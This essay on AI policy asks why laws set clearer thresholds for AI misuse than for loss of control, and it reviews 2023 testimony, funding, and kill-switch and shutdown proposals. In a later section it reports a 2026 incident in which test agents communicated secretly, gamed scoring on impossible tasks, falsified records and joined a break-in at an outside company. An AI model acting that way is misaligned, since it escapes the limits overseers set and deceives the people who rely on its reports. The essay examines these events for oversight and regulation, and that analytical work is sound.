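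Officials could treat AI models in the same way, starting an unfamiliar one at a high level and moving it down as evidence accumulated. For loss of control, they could also consider what the model has permission to do. But they would have a much shorter record to draw on than biologists, who can grade a germ using records of earlier outbreaks, or at least of related germs. Testing the levels against real incidents, as the framework proposes, is a sensible start, because a scale that put the models behind the Hugging Face break-in at its lowest level would be plainly wrong.

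The weakest part is the deadline, which would give the agencies six months to publish the levels and a plan to implement them. In June the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, wrote that metrics for loss of control and recursive self-improvement did not yet exist and that building the whole system would take years. Six months may be enough to write rough levels based on expert judgment, but not to establish that one level is more dangerous than the next.

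### Shutdown orders

California went further on November 18, when Governor Newsom published recommendations from the state's Government Operations Agency. According to the governor, the state would set minimum standards for all AI companies, and it could cap recursive self-improvement and order a company to shut a model down immediately in an emergency. These are proposals for new law, but Newsom has already signed SB 813, the bill on private verification organizations.

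The announcement does not define an emergency. This is a smaller defect than it seems, because emergency powers seldom have numerical triggers. California's governor, for example, can declare an emergency over conditions of "extreme peril" to people or property, and no statute sets a minimum number of people who must be in peril.

A shutdown order is also harder to define in other ways. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that proposals for AI kill switches leave unclear who decides, what gets shut off and when that is justified. Turning off a misbehaving agent inside a laboratory inconveniences a few researchers, but turning off a model that hospitals and power companies use every day could itself endanger people. A good statute would probably make the laboratory shutdown much easier, with a lower standard of evidence and no need to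 consult anyone outside the company.

The order also has to come early, because an order to the developer can't stop copies running on other people's servers. The state would therefore have to act on warning signs, such as the escape in May. A trigger that required loss of control itself would fail in the cases that matter most.

### What would a cap on self-improvement limit?

The Governor of California describes recursive self-improvement as a scenario in which a model "can design its own successor without human input". If this description were applied literally, a developer could easily avoid meeting it by having one employee approve the final design, because approval is human input even if the employee doesn't understand the design.

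A cap also needs a quantity, and this description has none. Lorica (2026), a commentator who is generally wary of new AI rules, points out in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* that borderline cases are already common. He asks whether a ban would cover a coding agent that improves a training pipeline, or one that runs experiments and selects the best results. He distinguishes a single limited improvement from an improvement to the process that produces further improvements. The distinction makes sense in theory, but a faster training pipeline could be either, depending on what the company does with it next.

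Lawmakers could instead limit the share of the work that AI does. Suppose people spend 2,000 hours on a new model and AI agents do the equivalent of 98,000 hours, or 98% of the work. To meet a legal limit of 95%, the company would need about 3,200 more hours of human work. It could get them by having two extra employees do paperwork for a year, while the agents designed the model exactly as before.

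A limit on the speed of progress, like the one Anterola and colleagues propose, avoids this trick but applies only after progress has accelerated.

A more promising approach is to regulate specific acts. A law could forbid an AI system to start a large training run, or to change the code that monitors it, unless a named person has approved it. Inspectors could check the company's logs for approvals. The person might still approve everything without reading it, so the law would have to specify what they must review. Such a law would preserve points at which people could stop an AI system from improving itself, though it would not prevent self-improvement on its own.

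Lorica finds it more practical to require companies to evaluate an internal model before using it to build the next one, though he asks who would set the criteria and doubts that a company's own assessment is enough. He is less convinced by proposals to require three to nine months of public use first. Customers who use a model to write emails may learn little about what it would do with access to a laboratory's training systems.

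### Are the misuse clauses more exact?

In the same texts, the words for misuse are hardly more precise than the words for loss of control.

| Text | Words on weapons | Words on control |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 executive order | "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" | "evasion of human control or oversight" |
| California's SB 53 | "expert-level assistance" | Evading the control of developer or user |
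| FRONTIER Act | "assistance that is not publicly available" | Evading the control of developer or user |
| Anthropic's draft | A biological weapon | A model escaping its developer's control |

"Substantially" isn't defined numerically, and experts vary. The FRONTIER Act's wording looks the most testable, since an evaluator could search for the same information elsewhere. The bill excludes information publicly accessible from a source "other than a foundation model", which comes close to setting a baseline without generative AI. But almost any tailored advice is "not publicly available" in some sense, even if it would barely help.

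SB 53's clause on cyberattacks applies when a model acts without meaningful human oversight, whether or not someone is misusing it. It would cover an attack by an agent that a criminal starts and leaves unsupervised, or by an agent that acts unprompted, but not an attack in which a hacker directs each step with a model's help. Weapons assistance is the only danger on California's list that requires the model to be helping someone. The federal bill partly fills the gap on human-directed cyberattacks by adding cyber weapons to the clause on assistance.

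These texts also give the two kinds of danger equal legal weight. They apply the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion to both, and they don't specify a probability for either. The imbalance appears only when a company has to turn the words into tests, because expert-level answers are easier to test for than a model's tendency to escape.

Anthropic's requirement of imminence might even make a threshold easier to apply to misalignment than to misuse. Someone who gets help from a model today may need years to build a biological weapon, and until the government finds that person, it can hardly show that an attack is about to happen. A judge can more easily see the danger when a model is caught escaping from its developer's network.

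## Did safety advocates choose to lead with bioweapons in 2023?

If advocates deliberately put misuse first, they probably did so before lawmakers had drafted much, while politicians were still deciding what to worry about. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and by the next summer Congress was holding hearings on AI. People who feared losing control of AI suddenly had an audience, and the rival explanation is that they used it to talk about bioweapons.

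### Two letters without bioweapons

The two best-known public appeals of spring 2023 did not lead with bioweapons. In March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, published an open letter calling on AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Its signatories, who included Bengio and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, worried about propaganda, lost jobs and "loss of control of our civilization", but did not mention biological weapons.

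In May the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an advocacy and research group, published a one-sentence statement. Its signatories said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They mentioned pandemics only as a comparison and did not describe how AI might cause extinction.

### The July hearing

Three people who had signed that sentence testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on July 25, and they ranked the dangers differently. *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023), from Anthropic's chief executive, has a separate section on biology. *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (Bengio, 2023) and *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (Russell, 2023) devote far more space to losing control of AI.

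| | Amodei | Bengio | Russell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse | A separate section, about a fifth of the text | Examples in a few places | One passage of a little over 200 words |
| Loss of control | Short passages on long-term risks | One of three main scenarios, with misalignment among four factors for governments to act on | The main theme from the first paragraph |
| Proposed response to loss of control | Tests could measure whether systems can escape | Ban powerful systems that are "not convincingly safe" | Withdraw systems that copy themselves or break into other computers |

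Amodei sorted risks by when he expected them. Bias and misinformation had already arrived, large-scale misuse was two to three years away, and trouble controlling autonomous systems would come later. He asked the senators to look mainly at misuse, especially of biology. He wrote that Anthropic had spent six months studying biological misuse with biosecurity experts and had found that its models could fill in some of the difficult steps, though "incompletely and unreliably". He expected that without safeguards they might fill in all of them within two to three years. His testimony gave no data, but he offered senators private briefings.

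He then said he was not starting with the long-term risks because they were abstract and distant, so policymakers would find them hard to tackle directly. He suggested dealing first with nearer risks, which would "serve as practice" for the later ones.

The choice is documented, since the head of an AI company who took loss of control seriously told Congress in public to begin with something else. But his reason was close to the legibility explanation. He was saying that lawmakers would find the long-term risks hard to work with, not that bioweapons would frighten senators more. He also raised loss of control, warning that rigorous standards might slow AI development substantially because AI systems were so difficult to control. Still, he gave it lower priority, saying that national security risks "should have top priority in testing", while tests "could" also measure a system's capacity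 to escape.

Bengio and Russell used bioweapons mostly as an illustration. Bengio used them to illustrate both misuse and misalignment. In one of his examples, a person asks an AI system to design a weapon, and in a more extreme one, an autonomous system hires people who unknowingly help it make a pathogen.

Russell wrote that nobody knew how to state a criterion that would prohibit only the systems that threatened human survival. He suggested regulating behavior instead, so that a company would have to take a system off the market if it copied itself or broke into other computers. An official could check for either. The Hugging Face break-in would have counted as unacceptable behavior under that rule, although the models were in an internal test, where a ban on sales has little effect. Congress therefore had a fairly clear proposal for addressing loss of control in 2023, from a witness at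 the same hearing where Amodei called long-term risks hard to approach through policy.

At least one advocacy group did not think the hearing had been about bioweapons. The Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2023) commended the witnesses and senators for their "substantive discussion of existential risks".

### Bletchley and the end of the year

The British government planned the November summit at Bletchley Park around both misuse and loss of control. Each had its own roundtable on the first day, as did unpredictable advances in AI and AI's effects on society. In the summit's declaration, 28 countries and the European Union warned of both intentional misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". But they said they were especially concerned about risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology.

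Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, had been less even-handed in a speech the week before. He began his list of dangers with chemical and biological weapons and ended it with losing control of AI, which he said could happen in "the most unlikely but extreme cases". He might have chosen that order without any influence from safety advocates.

In December 2023, senators held a private forum on "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is one of the oldest groups working on misalignment. In *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*, Bourgon (2023) chose to argue that people should expect to lose control of the future to very capable AI. So advocates as a group did not lead with bioweapons that year, though one prominent company did and some think tanks gave bioweapons a great deal of attention.

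### An hour in a classroom

The evidence for the biological danger was new and thin. In June 2023, Soice, Rocha and colleagues reported on a class exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* Students and instructors with no graduate training in science formed three groups of three or four. Each group had an hour to try to get GPT-4, Bing, Bard and other chatbots to help plan a deliberate pandemic. The paper was based on the groups' descriptions of what they had learned.

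Soice and colleagues concluded that as soon as scientists credibly identified a pandemic agent, chatbots would make it widely accessible, even to people with little laboratory training. They recommended that outside experts evaluate any new model larger than GPT-3 before the public could use it.

They acknowledged that the exercise was qualitative and "not a rigorous set of pre-registered experiments". The participants had already heard experts talk about biological risk, so they may have asked better questions than most novices would. Nobody did any laboratory work. Every group had chatbots, and participants could also use search engines on their own devices, so the exercise gave no estimate of counterfactual uplift, meaning what the chatbots added beyond what an ordinary search would have found.

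About seven weeks after the paper appeared, Bengio and Russell both cited it to the Senate. Russell introduced it as an experiment with MIT students and quoted its most alarming conclusions at length, but left out its stated limits. Bengio also linked to *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), a more cautious paper that left open whether chatbots teach dangerous subjects any better than search engines do.

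Experts put much more work into Anthropic's study, but outsiders couldn't examine it. The company declined to say more when a reporter asked about the findings that autumn, according to Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic*.

### The critics of the biological evidence

The most thorough criticism came from the pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn in *Propaganda or Science*. 1a3orn traced each citation about biological risk in an influential policy paper, which argued that some future models would be too dangerous to publish openly. Many led back to the MIT exercise. The best of the others led to Anthropic's statements, and nobody outside the company could see the data behind them.

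1a3orn wanted evidence on whether a chatbot gives people help they couldn't easily find elsewhere, and whether a lack of such help, rather than a lack of equipment or skill, stops attackers. In 1a3orn's view, none of the cited works had good evidence on either point, and the studies were set up in a way that could never have shown that open models were safe.

By then, researchers with ties to the MIT exercise had run a second study, again with no group limited to search engines. One of them replied under the post that the team had discussed adding such a group and decided against it, and agreed that it would have made the work more rigorous. The researcher also accepted that the study didn't show that current open models significantly raised the risk from non-experts, but maintained that more capable ones would. The policy paper had also included a footnote stating that it did not claim existing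 models were already too risky.

On the evidence available in 2023, 1a3orn was right. The first controlled trials, published in 2024, found little extra danger from the models of that time. The warnings about later models may still be right, but they rested on extrapolation, and politicians who heard about the classroom exercise could easily have taken it for proof.

1a3orn suspected a different motive. 1a3orn's post presents bioweapons as a justification for banning open models and says little about misalignment. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had a similar worry. The Decoder reported that he thought the risks of open models were overstated and that regulating them would give control of AI to a few corporations. Meta published the weights of its own models, so it had an interest in the outcome.

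### What one advocate told congressional staff

Public testimony may not reveal how advocates talked in private. *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, a dialogue between Akash and hath on the forum LessWrong, describes 50 to 70 meetings Akash had with congressional staffers in May and June 2023, while working at CAIS. Akash usually introduced the subject as global security risks from advanced AI. Akash had a longer list of dangers that included loss of control, superintelligence and recursive self-improvement, but "typically didn't emphasize" those three.

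The dialogue suggests why an advocate might hold back. Akash says that before GPT-4, many people in the field believed they would look crazy if they talked to policymakers about extinction. Akash still found some of this caution among safety advocates in Washington, whose culture discouraged people from simply saying what they thought and favored messages the audience was likely to receive well. One fairly prominent figure asked Akash not to hold the meetings at all.

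Later that year, Akash wished he had emphasized loss of control more. Staffers had been more open-minded than expected, and some said, without being asked, that they worried about "SkyNet-like AIs", a reference to the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films.

This is direct evidence that at least one advocate played down loss of control, but not that Akash replaced it with bioweapons. It also comes from one person's memory of meetings in which, as Akash points out, the staffers were supposed to be kind. A commenter with experience in Washington added that many staffers are hired for their skill at pretending to listen. By Akash's count, only about four of the staffers cared a lot about extinction and were well placed to help with legislation. It's hard to tell from this account whether a blunter message would have worked better.

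Staffers also kept asking for draft legislation, and Akash came to think they took people more seriously if they brought some. Advocates who need to bring a bill have a practical reason to choose a danger that is easy to write into one, even if they fear another danger more.

### The funding network

Reporters looked for evidence of a strategy in advocates' funding. In October 2023 Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, an investigation of Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2022 the foundation had set aside nearly $3 million for fellows whom the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a new nonprofit, placed in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The three senators leading on AI legislation under the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, each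 had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. The foundation had also given CAIS $5.2 million. Fortune (2023) described this as covert influence, which is a little strong, since Horizon named fellows on its website.

The grants to RAND are the most relevant to the bioweapons question. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million in April 2023 to study risks from advanced AI, and $10 million in May for biosecurity. In September Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist, testified to another Senate panel about existential risks from AI, particularly those involving biology. Senator Mitt Romney said that testimony from Alstott and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

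A month later RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, told an internal meeting that the institute's analyses had informed "a key executive action" due from the White House the following week, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. President Biden's executive order, which set a much lower compute threshold for models trained on biological data, followed on October 30. This is the most direct link anyone has traced between the foundation's money and a biological threshold, but Matheny did not say which analyses he meant or which grants had paid for them, and the head of a think tank has reason to talk up its influence. RAND said its rules prevent funders from affecting its conclusions.

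The critics Politico quoted mostly objected to the focus on existential danger. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared it would distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation and other harms that AI was already causing. Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University mocked the message as "blah blah blah" about the Terminator. These critics did not appear to think advocates were hiding loss of control behind bioweapons. A later article, *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, did describe effective altruists, whose philanthropic movement is close to Open Philanthropy, as particularly fixated on AI-made bioweapons. It quoted an anonymous biosecurity researcher who called their presence in Washington "an epic infiltration".

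The people involved denied directing anyone. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson said that many of its grantees didn't share its concerns about catastrophe. Remco Zwetsloot, who co-founded Horizon and co-developed the idea of structural risk, said that Horizon neither screened fellows for their beliefs about long-term risk nor sent them to particular offices. A 2022 Open Philanthropy document found by Politico said that the program would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but also that it valued ideological diversity.

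1a3orn had traced some of the same money to the biological research, including about $1.4 million for SecureBio, where two of the MIT paper's researchers worked. In the comments, an employee of another organization funded by Open Philanthropy could recall only one project that the foundation had requested in a year and a half, and it was unrelated to biology. 1a3orn had also approvingly cited a paper arguing that knowledge was not the main obstacle to making a bioweapon, and someone else pointed out that the foundation had funded the institute behind that paper too.

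These replies are reasonably good evidence that the foundation didn't dictate conclusions, but weaker evidence against the milder charge that a funder can shape a debate by choosing whom to support. The overlap between AI and biology also has an innocent explanation. Open Philanthropy had funded work on pandemics for years before ChatGPT existed, and people already working on pandemics would naturally ask how chatbots might affect the risk. Neither Politico nor 1a3orn produced an instruction from a funder to lead with bioweapons because the topic would persuade politicians, so that part of the rival explanation is an inference from who paid whom.

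### Was misuse good practice for misalignment?

Amodei may simply have believed what he told the Senate. By July 2023 Anthropic had already trained its models to refuse more biological questions and built systems to catch users who broke its rules, and a company that only wanted a talking point would have had little need to do either. But he could have believed that bioweapons were the nearest danger and also seen that they were the easiest one to raise.

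His forecast was only partly right. Anthropic added stronger biological safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer rule out the danger, but in the laboratory trial that summer, novices with AI were no more likely to finish the core tasks than those without it.

The idea that rules for misuse would also help with misalignment is easier to check against his recommendations. He asked Congress to require strong security for AI systems, to make new models pass safety tests both during development and before release, and to fund research on measurement. These measures could help against a misaligned model as much as against a terrorist. Anthropic's first safety policy, from September 2023, also covered both risks, since a model could reach the policy's third safety level either by substantially raising the risk of catastrophic misuse or by showing early signs of autonomy.

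Work on misuse moved faster than work on misalignment, and much of it consisted of refusals and checks on users, which do little about a model that acts on its own. In October 2025, more than two years after the hearing, Anthropic first published an assessment of the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work, and its researchers still presented it as a practice run.

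## Does ease of measurement or deliberate framing better explain the imbalance?

Amodei's 2023 testimony fits both explanations, because he chose to stress misuse and said he did so because it is difficult to make policy for long-term risks. Studying one person's motives more closely probably won't settle the matter. Comparing governments, industries and events may help more, since the two explanations predict different things about them.

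### What each explanation predicts

If ease of measurement explains the imbalance, lawmakers should write clearer triggers for misuse than for misalignment whoever advises them, and better tests for misalignment should soon lead to rules. If deliberate framing explains it, the emphasis on misuse should fade where safety advocates lose access to lawmakers and shift when they change their message.

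At least three other causes could produce the same imbalance. AI companies may support the rules they already know how to meet. New rules may focus on weapons and hacking because security agencies already handle those dangers. Or lawmakers may have neglected misalignment because, until 2026, no AI system had done anything alarming enough in public.

| Explanation | Expected if it is right | Evidence against it |
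|---|---|---|
| Legibility | The same imbalance under governments with different advisers; rules soon after better alignment tests | Precise rules for a danger nobody can measure |
| Framing | Emphasis that follows advocates' access and message | The same emphasis after advocates lose access |
| Industry preference | Company support for familiar tests, and resistance to costly or embarrassing duties | Companies asking for rules they cannot yet meet |
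| Existing mandates | Rules on dangers that an agency already handles | New powers written for misalignment |
| No visible incident | Little action before an incident and much more after it | Detailed rules for a harm that has never happened |

These causes overlap. For example, a rule that a company can meet is usually one that somebody can test, so ease of measurement and industry preference often predict the same law.

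### A change of government in Washington

President Trump's return to office in January 2025 is a useful test of the framing explanation. Advocates who had worked with the Biden administration lost much of their access, and some of Trump's advisers openly disliked them. But the new administration kept the emphasis on weapons. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The administration's AI Action Plan, published the next month, would require institutions that receive federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen their customers. Its proposals on controlling AI systems were mainly for research.

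Much the same imbalance persisted under officials who owed the advocates nothing. Framing may still have started the emphasis, since an idea can outlast the people who lobbied for it, but continued lobbying by those advocates poorly explains why it survived. The word "demonstrable" seems to point to ease of measurement, but it could equally be how national security officials describe the threats they have always handled.

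Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, with a similar emphasis on weapons, cyberattacks and crime. It still tests how models behave when they have a chance to attack outside systems, so a security mandate doesn't have to exclude misalignment.

### Europe and China

The EU's code of practice asks for measurable tiers for loss of control as well as for misuse, but the imbalance reappeared when OpenAI filled them in. Ease of measurement would explain this, though so would industry preference, because the companies write the tiers. Europe is also a poor test of the deliberate framing explanation because some of the same people were involved, including Bengio, who chaired one of the groups that drafted the code.

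China's AI Safety Governance Framework, a non-binding document from 2024, warns that AI could help non-experts make weapons and that AI systems could copy themselves and try to seize control from humans. It sets no numerical trigger for either danger.

China does set numerical thresholds for how chatbots respond. Under a technical standard from February 2024, a company offering a chatbot to the public must sample at least 1,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it is supposed to refuse, including questions meant to draw out content that threatens state power. The minimum refusal rate is a threshold on a disposition, because a refusal rate measures what a model tends to do.

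The Chinese standard is evidence that law can put a number on a disposition. Officials decided which answers were acceptable, and a state agency that had policed online content for years could apply those decisions. Testing for unacceptable answers is easier than testing for misalignment in one way, because the test questions closely resemble what ordinary users might type. A list of forbidden questions would reveal little about whether an agent will hide its work during a long task.

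Similar wording in Chinese and Western documents may come from shared advisers as well as from the nature of the risk. Stix and colleagues quote a definition of loss of control from a 2025 meeting in Shanghai, where experts from several countries signed a joint statement.

### Rules that need no scale of misalignment

Regulators can count loss-of-control incidents without measuring what a model is disposed to do. If difficulty of measurement were the only obstacle, we would expect lawmakers to have required broad reporting of these incidents from the start. But California's SB 53 generally requires a report only if the loss of control kills or injures someone.

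Difficulty of measurement can't explain that condition. Neither can a bias towards misuse, because the law applies the same condition to the theft of a model's weights. The condition may reflect companies' wish to report less, or a wish to spare the state from too many minor reports, but the law's text alone doesn't show which mattered.

Companies' behavior since then only partly fits the explanation of industry preference. Anthropic's draft bill would make it hard for the government to block a model, which suits a developer. But *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026 and that several industry leaders endorsed it. A slowdown is not a rule the companies already follow, although the leading companies might like one that also held back their rivals.

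### Other risks that were hard to measure

Bank regulators faced a similar problem after the 2008 financial crisis. They wanted stricter rules for banks whose failure could bring down others, but had no agreed way to measure that danger. A 2012 survey by Dimitrios Bisias and colleagues described 31 measures.

The Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, settled on a score made from five stand-ins: a bank's size, its links to other banks, how hard it would be to replace, its complexity and its cross-border business. For each, supervisors work out the bank's share of the total for a sample of large banks, then average the five shares. A bank with shares of 3%, 2%, 1%, 2% and 2% would average 2%, or 200 basis points (hundredths of a percent). That is above the cut-off of 130, so the bank would have to hold extra capital equal to 1% of its assets, weighted by their risk.

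The score regulators use to list globally important banks does not estimate the chance of a crisis, and it can miss a dangerous bank. Silicon Valley Bank was not on the list when it failed in March 2023, yet American officials invoked an exception for systemic risk to protect all its depositors. Regulators could still write a precise rule because they already had power over banks and detailed records of their business, and the 2008 financial crisis had made governments willing to accept an imperfect measure.

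Nuclear safety culture is closer to misalignment, because it concerns what an organization tends to do when nobody is checking. International experts introduced the term after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the reactor's thick steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. Investigators blamed the owner for putting production ahead of safety.

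Since 2006, inspectors from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission have looked for cultural weaknesses behind the faults they find at a plant, such as a habit of leaving problems unrepaired. They do this without putting a number on how much the staff care about safety. If the same weakness keeps turning up, the commission can look more closely and ask for an assessment of the plant's culture. The commission can also withdraw a plant's license. Its inspectors work at each plant full time, while no American official has comparable access to an AI company.

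A regulator can also act on a symptom. American stock exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day, without anyone measuring panic. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, suggests similar automatic "circuit-breakers" for AI and argues that governments could introduce them without much political difficulty. He recommends them for accidents, such as many agents interacting too fast for people to follow. He proposes a planned series of escalating measures for a system that is deliberately resisting control, since it may adapt to whatever people do. The comparison with stock markets is limited, because a misaligned model might hide the symptom that should trigger the breaker.

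These examples show that regulators can write rules without a direct measure, but they probably make it look easier than it is, because regulators succeeded in all of them. In banking and nuclear power, regulators also wrote many of the relevant rules after a disaster. That partly supports the explanation based on visible incidents, but AI companies wrote thresholds for biological weapons before anyone had used AI in a mass-casualty biological attack.

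### The July 2026 intrusion

The break-in at Hugging Face comes close to a natural experiment, in which one condition changes suddenly for reasons outside the researchers' control while others stay roughly the same. The break-in made misalignment visible to the public within days, but the methods for measuring it did not change.

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying what had happened. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks and were trying to find a way to fool the scoring system.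 Some recognized that the attack was outside their assignment and took part anyway. The investigators also found small falsifications by agents in about 7% of the records they examined.

The investigation had limits. The investigators had so much material that they left much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable, and OpenAI could remove confidential information from the published report.

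These findings don't provide a measure of misalignment. The 700 attackers were about 58% of the agents that used the message board. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that METR's president, Chris Painter, told the Senate that OpenAI had launched roughly 10,000 agents, and the attackers were only 7% of that total. Wijk and colleagues write of "tens of thousands" of agents, which would make the share even smaller. Even a complete count would give the rate for only one unusual exercise.

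### The response

The table sets out the main steps, with a judgment of how far the break-in could have caused each.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Could the break-in have caused it? |
|---|---|---|
| June 4 | House members release a draft bill on "catastrophic" AI risks | No |
| July 13 | Date on the posted draft of the AI Kill Switch Act | Almost certainly not |
| July 23 | The act's sponsors announce it and cite the break-in | It may have affected the timing and the publicity |
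| August | 51 House Democrats press OpenAI and Anthropic for answers | Yes, along with Anthropic's own incidents |
| September 10 | Senator Hawley opens an investigation of OpenAI | Yes, but an Anthropic researcher had also just resigned in protest |
| September 18 | Governor Newsom orders new safety recommendations | Partly |
| November 18 | California publishes the recommendations | Partly |

The June draft would also have barred states for three years from regulating AI model development (Grande, 2026, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). Congress was therefore already considering rules on AI catastrophes before the break-in.

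The Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, is the most revealing case. Virtualization & Cloud Review (2026) points out that the posted draft is dated three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion and eight days before OpenAI said its models were involved. The sponsors were evidently already working on loss of control before the public knew of the intrusion.

A bill proposed by US House lawmakers would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in a "loss-of-control scenario". Rozen (2026), in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, describes such a scenario as a risky action that the developer did not intend. According to The Next Web, the government could act if a model pursued an unintended goal, hid a capability from its monitors or resisted being shut down. It could also act if a model killed at least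 10 people or caused $100 million in damage. The sponsors wrote triggers for misaligned behavior without waiting for a scale to measure misalignment, and they gave the shutdown power to an existing security agency.

The bill exempts adversarial tests in controlled conditions, which might cover part of the incident its sponsors cited. OpenAI's agents were in a test, but the controls failed. A company could argue that the exemption applied until the agents escaped, and perhaps that it covered their preparations to escape.

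Also in July, six House members from both parties proposed independent security audits for the most powerful models, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. In *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*, Stanciuc (2026) reported in August on the letters from House Democrats, which also called for hearings.

Events in September are harder to attribute to the break-in. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) describes lawmakers as also responding to Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic researcher who resigned two days before Hawley opened his investigation. Coxon said that Anthropic and OpenAI cared more about beating competitors than about safety. Amodei also called for a slowdown that week, so the response to the break-in alone is clearest in July and August.

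Newsom vetoed a bill with a shutdown requirement in 2024 but asked his agencies how to impose one in 2026, although no agreed measure of misalignment had appeared in between. Kuang attributes the change to public alarm, and the governor's announcement of the November recommendations cites dozens of incidents in which models escaped from tests. AI had also become more capable, and Newsom had gained a chance to contrast himself with Trump, who called the talk of a slowdown a "conspiracy".

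By early December, none of this had produced a new loss-of-control threshold in American law. Lieu still hoped to pass his bill before the new Congress arrived (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). In California, Newsom said on December 1 that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the recommendations and that he would issue an order to help agencies prepare for them. Wolffe (2026), in *Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules*, thinks Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, is more likely to call any special session to pass them.

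### What the public worried about

Klaassen and Frazier report that in a September poll, six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity, and half wanted development paused. Associated Press' *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that eight in ten wanted AI kept under human control.

People were still more worried about misuse two months after the break-in, during a wave of news about "rogue" agents. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from late September, found that 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. When asked to choose, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous agents doing so. Many people may find a human villain easier to imagine. If so, politicians could put misuse first without any advocate's encouragement.

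The poll can't show how much the break-in changed that balance without earlier answers to the same question. The share of people expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives had barely changed since March.

### Attention without a new measure

Attention to loss of control rose before anyone had a better way to measure misalignment. At the Senate hearing on September 30, Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, said researchers had no reliable way to monitor models whose written reasoning humans can't fully understand. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to establish whether an agent would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether particular training caused its behavior. METR acknowledges that a full inquiry could take weeks or months.

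This is strong evidence against the claim that lawmakers can't take up a risk until somebody has measured it, but much weaker evidence against the narrower claim that they can't write a *precise* threshold without a measure. The summer's proposals relied on audits, emergency powers and lists of bad behavior, and used numbers mainly for deaths and damage. The ease-of-measurement explanation predicts this for a risk that has the public's attention but no scale to measure it on.

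Advocates' preparation gives some support to the framing explanation. By November 2025, as Stix and colleagues noted, SB 53, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill and the EU's code already included loss of control. Hawley later led the Senate hearing. People who had spent years raising the subject had texts and arguments ready when the incident became public, and they presented it as a sign of worse to come. Hobbhahn told senators that these were "our warning shots". One of the investigators used nearly the same phrase on the blog Planned Obsolescence.

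That doesn't support the specific charge that advocates hid misalignment behind bioweapons. After July they talked openly about loss of control, and politicians listened. But they did not get everything they asked for. The campaign site AI Special Session's *Newsom* demands an immediate cap on automated AI research, while the state's report recommends only a power to impose one later.

The senators' hesitation had little to do with measurement either. Gary Peters and Joni Ernst worried that restrictions would help China, while Ruben Gallego doubted that China's government, which tightly controls the internet, would let AI agents operate unchecked. Concern about China could hold back rules on both misuse and misalignment, so it explains why Congress has done little, but not why misuse has clearer triggers.

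### How framing and measurement feed each other

Deliberate framing and ease of measurement may be different stages of one process. Advocates choose a danger that officials can understand, funders pay researchers to test for it, and the tests then make it easier to regulate.

Suppose researchers have six usable tests for biological misuse and five for misalignment. Each year, funders pay for ten more tests, all in the field that already has more. After three years, there are 36 tests for biological misuse and still five for misalignment. Someone who saw only these totals would conclude that biological misuse was far easier to measure, although the initial gap was only one test. If the funders had divided the money in proportion to the existing tests, the ratio would have stayed at six to five.

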